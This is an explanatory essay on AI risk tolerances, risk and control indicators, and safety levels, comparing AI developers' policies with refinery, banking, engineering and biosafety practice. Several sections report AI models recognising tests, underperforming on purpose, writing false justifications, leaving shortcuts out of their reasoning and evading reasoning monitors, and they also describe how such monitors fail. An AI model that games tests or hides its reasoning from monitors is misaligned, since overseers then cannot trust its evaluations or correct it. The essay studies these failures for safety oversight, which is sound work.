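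People can still use a number to state how much risk they are willing to accept. A company that would tolerate a 1% yearly chance of killing 1,000 people differs from one that would tolerate only a 1 in a million chance, even if neither can prove how risky its models are. Readers can judge the two policies without any measurement, but they need measurable signals to check whether either company is keeping to its limit.

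The limit also needs a rule for who has the burden of proof when the risk is uncertain. Suppose a company's tolerance is 1% a year, and experts put the risk somewhere between 0.01% and 10%. If the company must show that the risk is below the limit, it cannot release the model, but if a regulator must show that the risk is above the limit, the regulator cannot stop the release.

Solomon and Nelson recommended including a range of error in the criterion itself. Starr aimed far below the limit, so that the plant would stay within it despite a large mistake. Under this approach, an AI developer whose estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 would have to aim for a thousandth of its stated tolerance. That might rule out some releases, and whoever sets the tolerance has to decide whether to accept that.

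## Risk indicators in AI development

A limit on rare disasters is hard to check directly. A plant with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an explosion and a plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance will both go most years without an explosion. Operators therefore track things they can observe more often, such as leaks, failed alarms or, for AI models, test scores. Such an indicator is of little use if it tracks the wrong danger, as happened at an oil refinery in 2005.

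### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol ingredients. They overfilled a distillation tower about 50 metres tall. Flammable liquid spilled out through a vent stack, and its vapour caught fire. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around trailers near the unit and injured about 180 people.

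The refinery's injury rate had been low, and BP had treated low injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Two inquiries criticised this in 2007, one by the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, and one led by the former Secretary of State James Baker. Most recorded injuries at a refinery are falls, strains and cuts. A company can reduce those with handrails and gloves while its valves and alarms wear out.

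The unit's earlier start-ups provided better evidence. The Board found that pressure and liquid levels in the tower had risen abnormally high in most start-ups over the previous five years, but the refinery had not investigated these incidents as near misses.

The tower's level gauge misled the operators in much the same way. It could measure only the bottom few metres of the tower. Once the liquid rose above that range, the gauge showed a slowly falling level while the tower filled. A separate high-level alarm also failed to sound.

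### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts harm or loss of control that has already happened, such as explosions or leaks. A leading indicator measures the condition of the controls before such an event, such as the share of safety valves overdue for a test. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the Chemical Safety Board asked the industry to agree on indicators for major accidents. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that arranges them in four tiers, from the most lagging to the most leading. The examples for the waterworks' chlorine tank are invented.

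| Tier | What it counts | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger releases | A burst hose sends gas over the fence |
| 2 | Smaller releases | A leak that staff stop within the site |
| 3 | Demands on safety systems | The automatic valve shuts because the pressure is too high |
| 4 | Upkeep and working practices | Valve tests that are overdue |

Events in the lower tiers are more common, so a site can see a trend in them within months. But linking an overdue test to a gas cloud takes a longer argument than linking a small leak to one, and that argument could be wrong.

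The labels "leading" and "lagging" are also relative. A failed valve test comes after bad maintenance and before a leak, so it is a lagging indicator of the maintenance and a leading indicator of the leak. The label matters less than whether there is good reason to think the indicator tracks the risk.

AI developers can count similar events. An attack that succeeds with a model's help belongs in the top tier, and a dangerous request that a filter catches resembles a demand on a safety system. However, developers' main indicator is a capability score, which measures the size of the hazard. Refineries rarely need to track hazard size because a tank holds about the same amount from year to year, whereas a new AI model may be far more capable than the one it replaces.

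The rate of everyday faults in AI models is comparable to the injury rate in other industries. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews Google's safety documents for the model of that name, which the company announced in October 2026. The model's rate of invented facts had fallen by more than two thirds, and its answers on health had improved. In the same documents, Google said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the company's thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Progress on everyday faults is welcome, but it is not evidence about the rarer and worse ones.

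### Indicators in banking

The term "key risk indicator" is common in banking, where it is used mostly for measures of operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, gave examples in 2003 that included failed trades, staff turnover and the frequency of errors.

Banks set thresholds for their risk indicators and decide in advance who must respond when each one is crossed. A bank might treat 20 unconfirmed trades a day as normal, require a manager to investigate at 50, and send the matter to its risk committee at 100. It might also track a key control indicator, such as the share of trades that staff check on time.

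A risk threshold achieves little if the response to a breach is a formality. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion closing the positions of one trader, Jérôme Kerviel, who had hidden huge unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. The bank's inquiry found that control staff had received dozens of alerts about his trading. They generally followed the procedure, asked him for an explanation and accepted it. Kerviel had previously worked in a department that supported traders and knew how the checks operated, which made the bank's indicators less reliable for his trading than for other traders'.

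### From a tolerance to paired thresholds

Campos and colleagues apply these ideas to AI. Their method turns a risk tolerance into numbers that a developer can check in daily work:

1. Set the tolerance. The developer can treat it as a budget and divide it among capabilities, for example by allowing more of it for coding, which brings a risk of cyberattacks.
2. Build a risk model that traces how a capability could lead to harm, with an estimate for each step.
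3. Choose key risk indicators, and use the model to set a threshold for each.
4. For each of those thresholds, work out how well the controls must perform to keep the risk within the tolerance. This is the key control indicator's threshold.
5. Measure both indicators throughout training and use. If a model reaches the risk threshold and the controls fall short of theirs, put development on hold until they improve.

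The third step is the hardest because a score on an ordinary test doesn't correspond to a known level of harm. Campos and colleagues suggest designing tests around specific harms. For example, experts would identify which hacking task a model must be able to complete before it raises a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. A model's score on a set of such tasks would then indicate real-world risk. Developers should also monitor indicators outside their own companies, such as how much criminals use language models and what new tools people connect to them.

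Controls need three kinds of indicator. Containment indicators describe how hard it is to steal the model. Deployment indicators measure, for example, how often users get past its safeguards. Assurance indicators concern positive evidence that a model able to cause serious harm will not do so. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no method that gave strong assurance for large language models.

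They want developers to do most of this before the final training run, because good security takes a long time to build and a company with a launch date will be tempted to relax its thresholds. Developers can use the known relationship between computing power and performance to forecast which thresholds a model will reach, then test the forecast during training.

In one example, presented as fictional, a developer whose model scores 60% on the hacking test Cybench must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. According to the source of the example, current methods cannot yet establish such a link with confidence.

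### A worked example

Suppose a developer sets its tolerance at a 1% yearly chance of a given attack. Its risk model indicates that once a model passes a certain capability score, criminals will make 20 attempts a year with the model's help, each with a 0.005 chance of success if nothing stops them. If the attempts are independent, the yearly chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰ ≈ 0.095,

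or about 10%. The controls must bring this down to 1%. If they stop a share *c* of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the yearly risk becomes

1 − (1 − 0.005 × (1 − *c*))²⁰.

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives *c* ≈ 0.90, so the controls must stop about 90% of those attacks.

Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold therefore determine the third. In the table, the chance of success per attempt stands in for the capability score.

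| What the developer fixes | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of 1%; success chance of 0.005 | Controls must stop about 90% of would-be successes |
| Tolerance of 1%; controls that stop 50% | The model's capability must stay below the score at which attempts succeed with a chance of about 0.001 |
| Success chance of 0.005; controls that stop 50% | The yearly risk is about 5%, whatever the policy states |

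Campos and colleagues describe the second row as the usual situation. Few controls exist for the most serious risks, so a developer must often take the controls as given and limit the capability. The third row describes a company that has chosen its test threshold and safeguards without stating a tolerance.

The 90% refers to attacks that would have succeeded, which come disproportionately from skilled attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of all harmful requests may block only the clumsy ones and do much worse against the attacks that would have succeeded.

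A developer can test the relevant quantity, the share of attacks its controls stop, but a single failure in a small sample considerably lowers confidence in the result. If testers mount 30 realistic attacks and the controls stop all 30, the testers can be about 95% confident that the controls stop at least 90% of such attacks. If one attack succeeds, that confidence falls to about 82%.

A developer needs outside indicators because risk can rise without any change in its own test results. For example, if the number of attempts rises from 20 to 60 a year, the yearly risk from the same model with the same controls rises to about 3%.

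### How developers' policies score

In December 2025, SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compares 12 companies' policies with this framework using 65 weighted criteria. On each criterion, a policy scores 0% if it does not mention the practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%.

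The part on analysing and evaluating risk, which covers tolerances and indicators, had a median of 17% and a best score of 28% (OpenAI).

| Criterion | Highest score | The rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk tolerance | 22% (Meta) | 9 of 12 below 10% |
| Capability thresholds stated in words | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) | All others lower |
| Watching for changes in outside risk | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 of 12 at 10% or below |
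| Security thresholds stated in words | 90% (G42) | Most below 50% |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | 10% | Nobody higher |
| Argument that the paired thresholds keep risk within the tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 6 of 12 at 10% or below |

Eight of the 12 also scored 10% or below on numerical thresholds for risk indicators. Many policies refer to "meaningful uplift", meaning significant help to an attacker, without defining "meaningful". OpenAI sets more exact thresholds for AI that improves AI. One is reached when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

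SaferAI scored companies against its own framework, and it had helped G42, which came third, write its policy. The scores also rate what a policy contains, not whether the company follows it or whether its thresholds are sensible. Other ratings, which also count research and model documentation, rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave them almost equal scores. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored. The finding that no company had a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse depends less on the scoring method, since readers can check whether a policy gives a number.

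The gap also makes California's SB 53 harder to enforce. Under the law, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is difficult to prove that a company crossed a threshold it never defined.

### When a test score stops tracking the risk

Even a well-defined threshold is unreliable if the score compared with it is wrong. One cause of wrong scores is weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out the most that a model can do. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 10% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but a criminal who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. Better tools or more computing power per question can widen the gap between the test score and what users can get the model to do, and people may invent those tools after the model's release.

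Campos and colleagues therefore want tests to estimate the upper limit of a model's ability, using at least as much effort as an attacker would. In the worked example, if weak elicitation hid a true success chance of 0.02, controls that stop 90% of attacks would leave a yearly risk of about 4%, four times the tolerance. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' policies on whether they explain how testing matches attackers' efforts, giving OpenAI 90% and five companies 0%. Only Anthropic specified how often it would test in terms of both elapsed time and added computing power.

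A score can also be a poor guide to real use. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* cites a Bloomberg report that some Google employees doubted whether Argon's test results matched its practical ability, especially in programming. Developers have a commercial reason to tune models for well-known tests. If a risk indicator relied on an inflated score, the model would look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer error. A test understates the danger when it leaves out a skill that an attacker needs, such as deceiving people.

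The link between a model's abilities and actual harm is even weaker. In a safety report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios highly uncertain because it had little historical data. Google used the estimates to decide which scenarios to study first.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a November 2026 study in which OpenAI looked for written signs that six models suspected a test. On one test, the models expressed this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. The study could count only suspicions that the models put into words.

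In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and to run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Through training, a language model can also learn to recognize the signs of a test, even if no one programmed or intended it to.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognised tests much more often than its predecessor, with mixed evidence on how much this mattered. He also quotes reasoning in which the model decides against tampering with a piece of software because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but the reason would not apply if the model expected no researchers to be watching. Google's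 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on whether the model recognised its biology tests or deliberately underperformed in them.

### When training changes the signal

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to search this text for signs of misconduct. These signs are among the few indicators that can reveal a problem before the model acts. Their usefulness depends on how well the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

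Training can break the connection between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to stop taking shortcuts or only to stop mentioning them, since both avoid the penalty. The second can happen without any intention to deceive. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would then record an improvement, even if the model took as many as before.

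According to thezvi, Google warns that relying too heavily on a model's written reasoning, and especially training on it directly, could make that reasoning useless as a signal.

Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether two models acknowledged using hints about the answers to test questions. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications. Later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava suggests that checking whether a model mentions the hint is too harsh a test, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that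 failed this test counted as faithful by other measures.

### Gaming in older industries

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. For example, a company that pays bonuses for a low injury rate gives its staff a reason to work more safely, but also a reason not to report a sprained wrist.

Organisations can also change how they measure risk. In January 2012, an investment office at JPMorgan exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The bank adopted a new model that cut the estimate by about half. The office kept adding to its positions and eventually lost about $6 billion.

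xAI's policy offers a milder parallel. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's model Grok 4 later exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and that the final policy, published in August 2025, no longer contained them. xAI may have had good reasons for the change, but a threshold gives little reassurance if it is removed after a model exceeds it. A public record of changes and the reasons for them would at least let outsiders judge them.

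Rewarding a low injury rate can lead workers to hide injuries, but an investigator who offers confidentiality can still learn about them from the workers. Penalising a model's written reasoning can similarly teach it to leave out the shortcuts it takes. Investigators have no one to interview about those shortcuts, so they have to find them in the model's actions.

### Protecting the signal

The simplest precaution is to keep the indicator out of training. In its safety report, as quoted by thezvi, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, and it urges other developers to preserve readable reasoning too. The drawback is that a developer that catches a model misbehaving cannot simply train it until the monitor stops flagging it. The developer must find and fix the cause, such as a training task that rewards cheating. The precaution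 is also incomplete, since other training can affect the model's reasoning indirectly.

Some evidence suggests that models are bad at deliberately disguising their reasoning. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026), researchers told models to follow rules while reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models managed this less than 10% of the time, though they did far better when the rules applied to their final answers. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the success rate by at most four percentage points.

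This is encouraging about deliberate concealment, but less so about the effects of training. A model that has learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning can do so without following an instruction to hide them. Models may also be getting better at disguising their reasoning. thezvi reports that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, although it then performs worse on hard tasks.

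Developers can use several risk indicators that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. They could combine capability tests, trials with human volunteers, records of real use, and checks of both what a model wrote and what it did. If fewer shortcuts by the model are reported but direct inspection of its finished work finds as many as before, the reporting has become less reliable.

More information does not always help a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. A plausible explanation may have led it to dismiss a correct suspicion, as Kerviel's explanations did with the bank's control staff, but OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor a cause.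 In other experiments, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

The institute also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective. Independent testing between companies is possible, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results.

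Monitors, like alarms, need testing. A developer can plant known violations among ordinary records and count how many the monitor finds. A similar test in the British simulation showed that the extra text made the monitor worse.

When the signals remain unclear, a developer can treat a threshold as reached unless its tests rule that out. Google added safeguards to Argon on roughly this basis. This approach is sensible when elicitation is weak or models recognise tests, because doubt about the score leads to more protection. But once a company assumes that every new model is dangerous, the capability score no longer distinguishes between models. Risk then depends on how well the safeguards work, and none of the 12 policies sets a measurable threshold for their performance against misuse.

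## Safety levels in industry, biology laboratories and AI companies

Engineers at a chemical plant can use a number from 1 to 4, called a safety integrity level, to state how well a safeguard must work. Biologists also assign their laboratories safety levels from 1 to 4. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adapted the biologists' scale for AI. A higher number means stricter protection on all three scales, but the three fields assign the numbers in very different ways.

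### How engineers calculate a level

IEC 61508 is a standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep equipment safe. The IEC wrote it to apply to all industries, published it between 1998 and 2000, and revised it in 2010. At a waterworks, it would cover the sensor, small computer and automatic valve that together shut off the chlorine when a hose bursts. Engineers call shutting off the chlorine in this way a safety function.

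The same standard can serve a waterworks and a railway because the required level depends on two figures that any industry can try to estimate: how often an accident would happen without the safety function, and how often is tolerable. With invented figures for the waterworks, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Estimate the accident rate without the function. A burst hose would gas the neighbours 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years.
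2. Set the tolerable rate, here 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.
3. Divide the tolerable rate by the unprotected rate. 0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002, so the function may fail at most 0.002 of the times it is needed, or once in 500.
4. Look up the level that contains this figure.

| Level | Share of the times it is needed that the function may fail | Accidents become rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
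| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The valve system therefore needs level 2. If the required level is above 4, the engineers must add other kinds of protection or change the plant.

The required level depends on the rest of the site. If a sealed building contained nine out of ten leaks, the unprotected rate would fall to 0.005 a year. The function could then be allowed to fail 2% of the time, and level 1 would be enough. This assumes that the building and the valve fail independently.

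Engineers use the failure rates of a system's parts and the time between tests to check that the system meets its target. Suppose the sensor, computer and valve together develop 0.004 hidden faults a year and staff test them annually. A fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the system is out of action 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002 of the time, which meets the target exactly. If staff test only every two years, the figure doubles to 0.004, which is still within level 2, but accidents would happen at twice the tolerable rate. Each level covers a tenfold range, so engineers have to keep the target figure as well as the level.

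For functions that work continuously, such as a train's speed control, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. The strict end of level 4 is one dangerous failure per billion hours, the same as the US aviation limit for catastrophic failures.

These calculations do not suit design faults, so for software IEC 61508 instead lists development methods, such as independent review and more thorough testing, which become more demanding at higher levels. No formula shows that a program written with the level 3 methods fails a tenth as often as one written with the level 2 methods. Engineers can call software "level 2" only because the team followed the level 2 process, which is circular. Part of the level therefore rests on expert judgement, even though this is the most mathematical of the three scales.

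### From factories to cars

Industries adapted IEC 61508 for their own equipment. Process plants use IEC 61511, railways use IEC 62279 for software, and machine builders use IEC 62061. All three standards kept the numbered levels.

The car industry changed more. Its version, ISO 26262, appeared in 2011 and has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D. A waterworks can estimate how often its own hose will burst. A carmaker sells a million cars to people who drive them on different roads, and a driver can often prevent a fault from becoming a crash. Engineers therefore rate each hazardous situation on three scales:

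- Severity runs from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from 1 (a very rare driving situation) to 4 (a common one, such as more than 10% of driving time).
- Controllability runs from 1 (at least 99% of drivers would avoid harm) to 3 (fewer than 90% would).

The standard gives the level in a table, but adding the three ratings produces the same answer. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough. The ratings in these examples are illustrative.

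| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering assistance pulls the car sideways on a motorway | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Both headlights go out on an unlit road | 3 | 3 | 2 | B |
| A door mirror folds in while the car is moving | 1 | 4 | 1 | None |

The tolerable accident rate no longer appears in the calculation, because the committee built its view of acceptable risk into the table. The ASIL then determines how reliable the hardware must be. At ASIL D, for example, the target is less than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours. Even with such targets, a carmaker cannot convert an ASIL directly into one of the levels in IEC 61508.

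Controllability also depends on somebody being able to react. In a driverless car, most faults would get the worst controllability rating unless pedestrians or other drivers could get out of the way.

### What machine learning strained

A conventional safety program starts from written requirements, and reviewers can trace each line of code back to one of them. Nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising a pedestrian, who might be in a wheelchair, under an umbrella or in a costume. Engineers instead train a neural network on examples, and it may not be able to handle cases the examples leave out.

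Some of the prescribed tests are also of little use for neural networks. At higher levels, testers must show that their tests have exercised every line and decision in the code. Processing a single picture can run every line of code in a simple image-recognition network, but this shows almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in software for functions at level 2 or above.

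Testers can check the network as a whole against modest reliability targets. If it handles about 1,500 realistic cases without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 0.2% of such cases. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100 million hours, they would need about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Engineers avoid such tests for hardware by calculating its failure rate from those of its parts, but a neural network's parts have no equivalent failure rates.

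Standards committees responded with three documents. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that driving functions cause even though nothing has broken, including hazards from foreseeable misuse. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They look for conditions that trigger hazardous behavior, such as low sun that blinds a camera, and then improve the sensors or restrict where the function works. Finally, they test on roads and in simulation to find hazardous scenarios they missed, and judge the result against acceptance criteria set for the function. ISO 21448 does not define its own safety levels.

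ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report that gives non-binding guidance on AI in safety functions for any industry. It divides AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can follow existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully follow them, but other known methods can make up the difference. Nobody has identified adequate methods for class III. The report also distinguishes uses in which AI makes safety decisions from those in which it only helps engineers develop the system or has no effect on safety.

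ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a provisional specification for cars, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that contain AI. Developers must set safety requirements for the component, manage its training data as carefully as its code, argue from evidence that it is safe enough, and keep monitoring it on the road. None of the three documents contains a formula for converting a neural network's test accuracy into a safety integrity level.

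Engineers can often avoid needing such a formula. A neural network might choose the car's path while a simple program measures the distance to the nearest object and brakes if that distance is too short. The safety level then applies to the simple program. This works when a short rule can describe the danger, but no short rule can identify every conversation that would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers of language models therefore use other learned models as filters, and those filters need such a formula too.

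### Biosafety levels

Since 1984, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health have published a joint laboratory manual that describes four biosafety levels.

| Level | Example | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open benches and handwashing |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; a ventilated cabinet for work that creates droplets |
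| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | All open work in cabinets; air flows into the laboratory, not out |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply |

Biologists set biosafety levels by considering how the organism spreads, how ill it makes people, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists, rather than by calculating them from an accident rate. They usually know these things because the organism has already infected people or animals. The level also depends on what the laboratory does with the organism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US laboratories could test patients' swabs at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus.

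A laboratory's safety level protects people only if staff know what they are handling. In June 2014, CDC scientists in a level 3 laboratory treated anthrax bacteria to kill them and sent the samples to colleagues in lower-level laboratories, who took precautions suited to dead bacteria. The treatment may have left some bacteria alive, so dozens of staff were potentially at risk, though nobody fell ill.

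In 2020 the World Health Organization moved its manual away from the four levels because people had come to assume that an organism's risk group determined the laboratory it needed. The new edition starts with a risk assessment of the organism, the procedure and the staff, and adds precautions to a common minimum. So biologists, too, have found fixed levels too rigid, even though they understand their organisms far better than AI developers understand their next models.

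### Anthropic borrows the ladder

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on biosafety levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy covered catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | What the model can do | Main protection |
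|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | None |
| 2 | Give some dangerous information, but too unreliably to be useful | Training to refuse requests; security against opportunistic thieves |
| 3 | Substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of surviving and copying itself without help | Security against criminals and other non-state attackers; no release until expert testers find no risk of catastrophe |
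| 4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. It committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards.

Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison with biology was flawed, because the highest biosafety level covers dangerous pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. It called this "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model. A laboratory can also choose its precautions before a sample arrives, but a developer discovers many of a model's abilities only during or after training. In remarks for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic compared this with a new car that might suddenly have a rocket boost.

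One criterion for level 3 was numerical, and a model would meet it by succeeding at 50% of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself. An engineer at the waterworks would have derived such a threshold from a tolerable risk, but Anthropic did not.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would also measure a model's added risk against a baseline world without other advanced AI. It was not acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk "just because other language models pose a catastrophic risk". This kept the baseline from rising each time a competitor released a model.

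### The road to level 3

Anthropic loosened its safety levels before it first used level 3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0 of October 2024 limited the term "ASL" to groups of safeguards; it had previously applied to models as well. Anthropic also replaced preset tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. A model's ability to survive and copy itself no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards.

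The first policy included something like an engineer's safety margin, a sixfold buffer in scale between tested models and the next threshold. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict the size of a margin. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed figure. The waterworks can use a margin because its valves wear out predictably, but Anthropic had no comparable way to predict what a larger model would be able to do.

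In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance because, it said, dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". On 14 May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model.

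Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, the first time it had used them. The essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) cites a *Time* report that evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed level 3, but its policy required the stronger protections unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

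The new protections included:

- classifiers (separate AI models) that screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- rewards for outsiders who find ways past the classifiers;
- more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned;
- limits on how fast data can leave secure systems, which make it harder to steal such a large file unnoticed.

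These measures are substantial, and the data limit makes clever use of the model's size. Anthropic wrote that tests before release suggested the classifiers could "substantially reduce" successful attacks. It set no maximum failure rate comparable to the chlorine valve's 0.002, so "level 3" described the measures Anthropic had installed more than how well they had to work.

### Why Anthropic stopped defining higher levels

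Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. In a post explaining it, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons.

Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and newer models had appeared by the time it finished. Anthropic used stronger safeguards in such cases, but its uncertainty about the risk made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act.

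Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models crossed each threshold, but policymakers had come to prioritize economic growth and competition.

Finally, Anthropic doubted that it could reach the higher levels alone. It cited a report in which RAND concluded that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

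Williams and Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A chemical company also saves money if its engineers underestimate how often a hose bursts, but outsiders can compare the estimate with leak records from many plants. No similar record exists for catastrophes caused by AI.

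### What the levels still do

As of version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, AI Safety Levels play a much smaller role than before. According to an appendix, Anthropic still uses them to describe the protections on its existing models. For future abilities, it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and now asks what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk.

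The policy lists four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- AI that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage making a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams.

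For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. In its own plans for both weapons thresholds, level 3 is a minimum that it will maintain or improve. Under the industry recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The levels no longer determine which safeguards come next, and the policy does not define a level 4.

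The commitment to pause is also narrower. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards and that Anthropic's are worse. Otherwise, if its board and an independent trust approve, it may proceed partly because other companies' models pose similar dangers. This reverses the 2023 principle, which excluded other companies' models from the baseline.

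Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to replace judgement with a number. It is met if, among other conditions, AI research probably makes progress twice as fast as expected without major help from AI. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). But someone must still estimate what progress would have been without AI's help. After changing the wording in April and again in July, Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

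### A broken promise or an honest correction

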